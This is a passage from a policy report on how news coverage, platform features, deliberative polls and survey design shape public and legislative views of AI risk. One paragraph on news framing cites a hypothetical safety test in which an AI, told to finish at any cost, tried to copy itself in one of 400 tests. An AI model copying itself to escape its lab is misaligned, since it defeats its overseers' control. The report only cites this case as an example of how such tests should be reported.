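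Notes can also make replies angrier, by about 13% in another study that Mohammadi and colleagues review. A correction can therefore make a conversation both more accurate and more hostile. The calmer feeds reduced hostility but did not improve knowledge.

Notes work best on claims that people can check, such as how much water a prompt uses or whether a video is real. They work less well on estimates such as the probability of extinction, which volunteers can't look up. Notes on divisive subjects are also less likely to win approval from both sides, so the system may become less useful for claims about AI if opinions on the subject continue to divide along party lines.

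### Base rates and forecast ranges in the news

Journalists can add context before a story spreads instead of a day later. For the hypothetical safety test at the start of this report, an editor could replace "AI tries to escape lab" with "Told to finish at any cost, AI tried to copy itself in one of 400 tests". For a story about extinction, a reporter could give the median estimates from both superforecasters and AI researchers instead of quoting one expert.

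These additions can also mislead readers. One failure in 400 tests doesn't mean a 1-in-400 chance of failure in ordinary use, because engineers choose tests to provoke problems. A wide range of forecasts may leave readers thinking nobody knows anything, even when every expert agrees that the risk is well above zero.

The experiments on AI coverage described earlier varied a story's subject, tone or wording, so they can't show whether including base rates or ranges makes readers' beliefs more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving people the same story with or without the number of tests run, then asking how often the model had misbehaved and how dangerous they think it is. Answers about frequency would show whether readers took in the figure, and answers about danger would show whether it affected their view of the risk.

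### How a deliberative poll works

Instead of changing what millions of people see, organisers can inform a small sample of the public and report what its members think. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, is the best-known advocate of doing this with a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The main steps are:

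1. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, and everyone completes a questionnaire.
2. Participants read a briefing that sets out policy options, with arguments for and against each. Outside reviewers check it for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants discuss the options in small groups and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts with different views answer the questions in front of all the groups.
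5. Each participant completes the original questionnaire again.
6. Where there is a control group, organisers compare the changes with the answers of similar people who didn't take part, since outside events can change opinions too.

Citizens' assemblies also choose members partly by lottery, but the members usually meet for longer than participants in a deliberative poll and write recommendations together. Officials therefore get a negotiated text instead of the set of individual opinions that a poll produces.

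### Deliberations on AI

Stanford ran an early deliberative poll on AI with Meta in 2023. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found that opinions changed significantly and that people who used AI and people who didn't moved closer together. In Brazil, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 77.6% to 81.7%, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). After deliberating, 54.4% of American participants in 2023 saw a positive impact, compared with 47.2% in a 2025 forum. The two forums had different participants, so the drop doesn't show that deliberation made anyone more negative.

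The 2025 forum on AI agents involved 503 people in the United States and India. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to using them in medicine and finance with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Policymakers can use this result more easily than a measure of general worry, because it identifies a condition that would change people's minds.

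In another poll, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covered software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists control groups of 273 and 67 people. The Colorado sample was small, and a simple random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

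Colorado narrowed the law in 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that companies using such software no longer have to complete lengthy impact assessments. The rewrite came from a working group that met behind closed doors and included the head of the state's chamber of commerce, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. It is unclear whether the poll influenced the rewrite.

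The lab also helped organise a symposium on public attitudes to AI in December 2025, which two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna, attended. According to the Hoover Institution, which hosted the event, Khanna said policymakers would have to contend with a distrustful public and suggested working to improve AI's reputation. Lawmakers who hear about public distrust can therefore treat it as a reason to reassure people rather than to change policy.

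### A Swiss assembly and an Irish jury

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss university, organised with the University of Geneva. Over four days in November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues, set objectives for each and voted on the final proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In a survey at the end, participants reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

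In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in health care and called for strong legislation and regulation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). An Irish parliamentary committee then recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology in its first interim report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*). The committee was still asking for one in its second report in June 2026, and its vice chair appealed to the government to set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

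Some advocates want to use assemblies for the largest AI risks. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. They argue that companies and governments might all prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. Inspectors chosen by the companies can't remove that fear, so Landemore and Tang want a witness independent of companies and governments. A representative assembly could be that witness if rival governments trusted it, though it isn't obvious that they would.

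### Objections to deliberation

Organisers can influence the result through the questions they ask and the speakers they invite. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that the forum asked "How should AI agents be used?", which assumes that people should use them. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the organising centre gave the main introduction to AI and spoke again on the second day. The assembly's final proposals included lasting research funding, with the centre's university named as one possible recipient.

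The Swiss participants rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. None of the participants' proposals directly addressed losing control of AI, although 63% of respondents to the survey before the assembly had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants may have found other issues more urgent, and their opening statement did ask for limits on AI making decisions on its own.

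To address this objection, Stanford had academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vet the forum's briefing materials. A better safeguard would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, written by people with opposing views, and check whether the groups reach different conclusions. If they do, the result depends heavily on who writes the briefing.

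A second problem is that people who volunteer differ from those who don't. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted lottery partly corrected this, reducing the share with higher education from 49.2% of volunteers to 37.5% of the final group. But weighting by education and politics can't correct for interest in AI, which might be why somebody gives up two weekends to discuss it.

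Participants also stop resembling the public once they have spent days learning about AI. Supporters reply that the result is meant to estimate what people would think if they had time to study the subject. But that estimate is a poor forecast of how voters will react to a law, since most of them won't have read the briefing.

Critics of deliberation point out that governments can ignore its results. Officials could commit in advance to answering each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. They shouldn't have to accept every recommendation, because voters didn't elect the 40 participants and can't remove them.

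Opinions may change without becoming more accurate. The Swiss participants left with a more favourable view of AI, while the audience at the Harvard event on extinction left more worried. Different speakers might have reversed either change. A mistake in the briefing can also mislead the whole group, as the shared media error did in the earlier voting example. Organisers could check accuracy by including factual questions and short-term forecasts in both questionnaires and scoring the answers.

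### What better survey questions reveal

Most lawmakers will see ordinary polls far more often than deliberative ones. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans which words described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A legislator can't tell from these answers which dangers people have in mind, how likely they think those dangers are or what they would give up to avoid them.

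Consider three invented voters who give the same answer to a question about worry:

| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about AI? | Very | Very | Very |
| What is the chance that AI causes a disaster killing a million people by 2050? | 2% | 40% | Don't know |
| What is your main reason for worrying? | Companies are taking risks without our consent | Nobody will be able to control it | It may take my job |
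| Would you accept a one-year delay in new medical AI to allow safety checks? | Yes | No, the checks wouldn't work | No |

Ana's support for checks doesn't depend on believing the risk is high, so persuading her that it's low may not change her mind. Ben would need evidence that checks work to support them. Chloe may care more about unemployment insurance than about the size of the risk or whether checks work. A poll that measured only worry would make all three seem to want the same thing.

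Some people give a number without meaning much by it, so pollsters can also ask for the chance of the same disaster by two different dates. Someone who gives a lower chance by 2100 than by 2050 has probably misunderstood the question or guessed.

Pollsters can also measure how far support for a policy depends on beliefs about risk. They could tell half the sample to assume a 2% chance of disaster and the other half to assume 10%, then ask both whether they support the same law. If 65% of the first group and 70% of the second support it, most of the support doesn't depend on which figure is right. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on that five-point difference would be about four points.

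Some organisations already ask more informative questions. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud, then sorted the transcripts into categories. This captures reasons a pollster might not have thought to list, although the choice of categories affects the result. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) surveyed more than 40,000 Americans on 14 topics, including AI, and based nearly all its questions on proposals from Congress or the executive branch.

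Pollsters should separately measure how much priority people give AI relative to other issues. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. A legislator might ignore AI after seeing only the ranking, or think it was already deciding elections after seeing only the rise.

### Which remedy corrects which problem?

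The options act at different points between the newsroom and the legislature:

| Option | What it could correct | Strength of evidence | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hostile ranking | Exposure to hostile posts | Good for small changes in feelings between parties; no gain in news knowledge | Platforms, or users who choose another feed |
| Community Notes | Exposure to false claims, and belief in them | Fairly good once a note appears; weak for disputed forecasts | Platforms and volunteers |
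| Base rates and forecast ranges in news | Belief | Unknown for AI risk | Reporters and editors |
| Deliberative polls and assemblies | Beliefs of participants, and the signal to policymakers | Good that opinions change; weak that they become more accurate or affect policy | Governments, universities and funders |
| Better survey questions | The signal to policymakers | Good that wording changes answers; little direct evidence of better policy | Pollsters and their clients |

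Better survey questions are the easiest place to start, because pollsters can add them to their next survey without a platform's cooperation. They would show legislators more clearly what people believe, including what they get wrong. For a bill that depends on technical facts, such as one requiring approval before a company releases a powerful model, a legislature could also commission a deliberative poll while it can still amend the text. The legislature should let the bill's supporters and opponents write competing briefings, and publish the answers given before and after deliberation so that everyone can see which arguments changed participants' minds.
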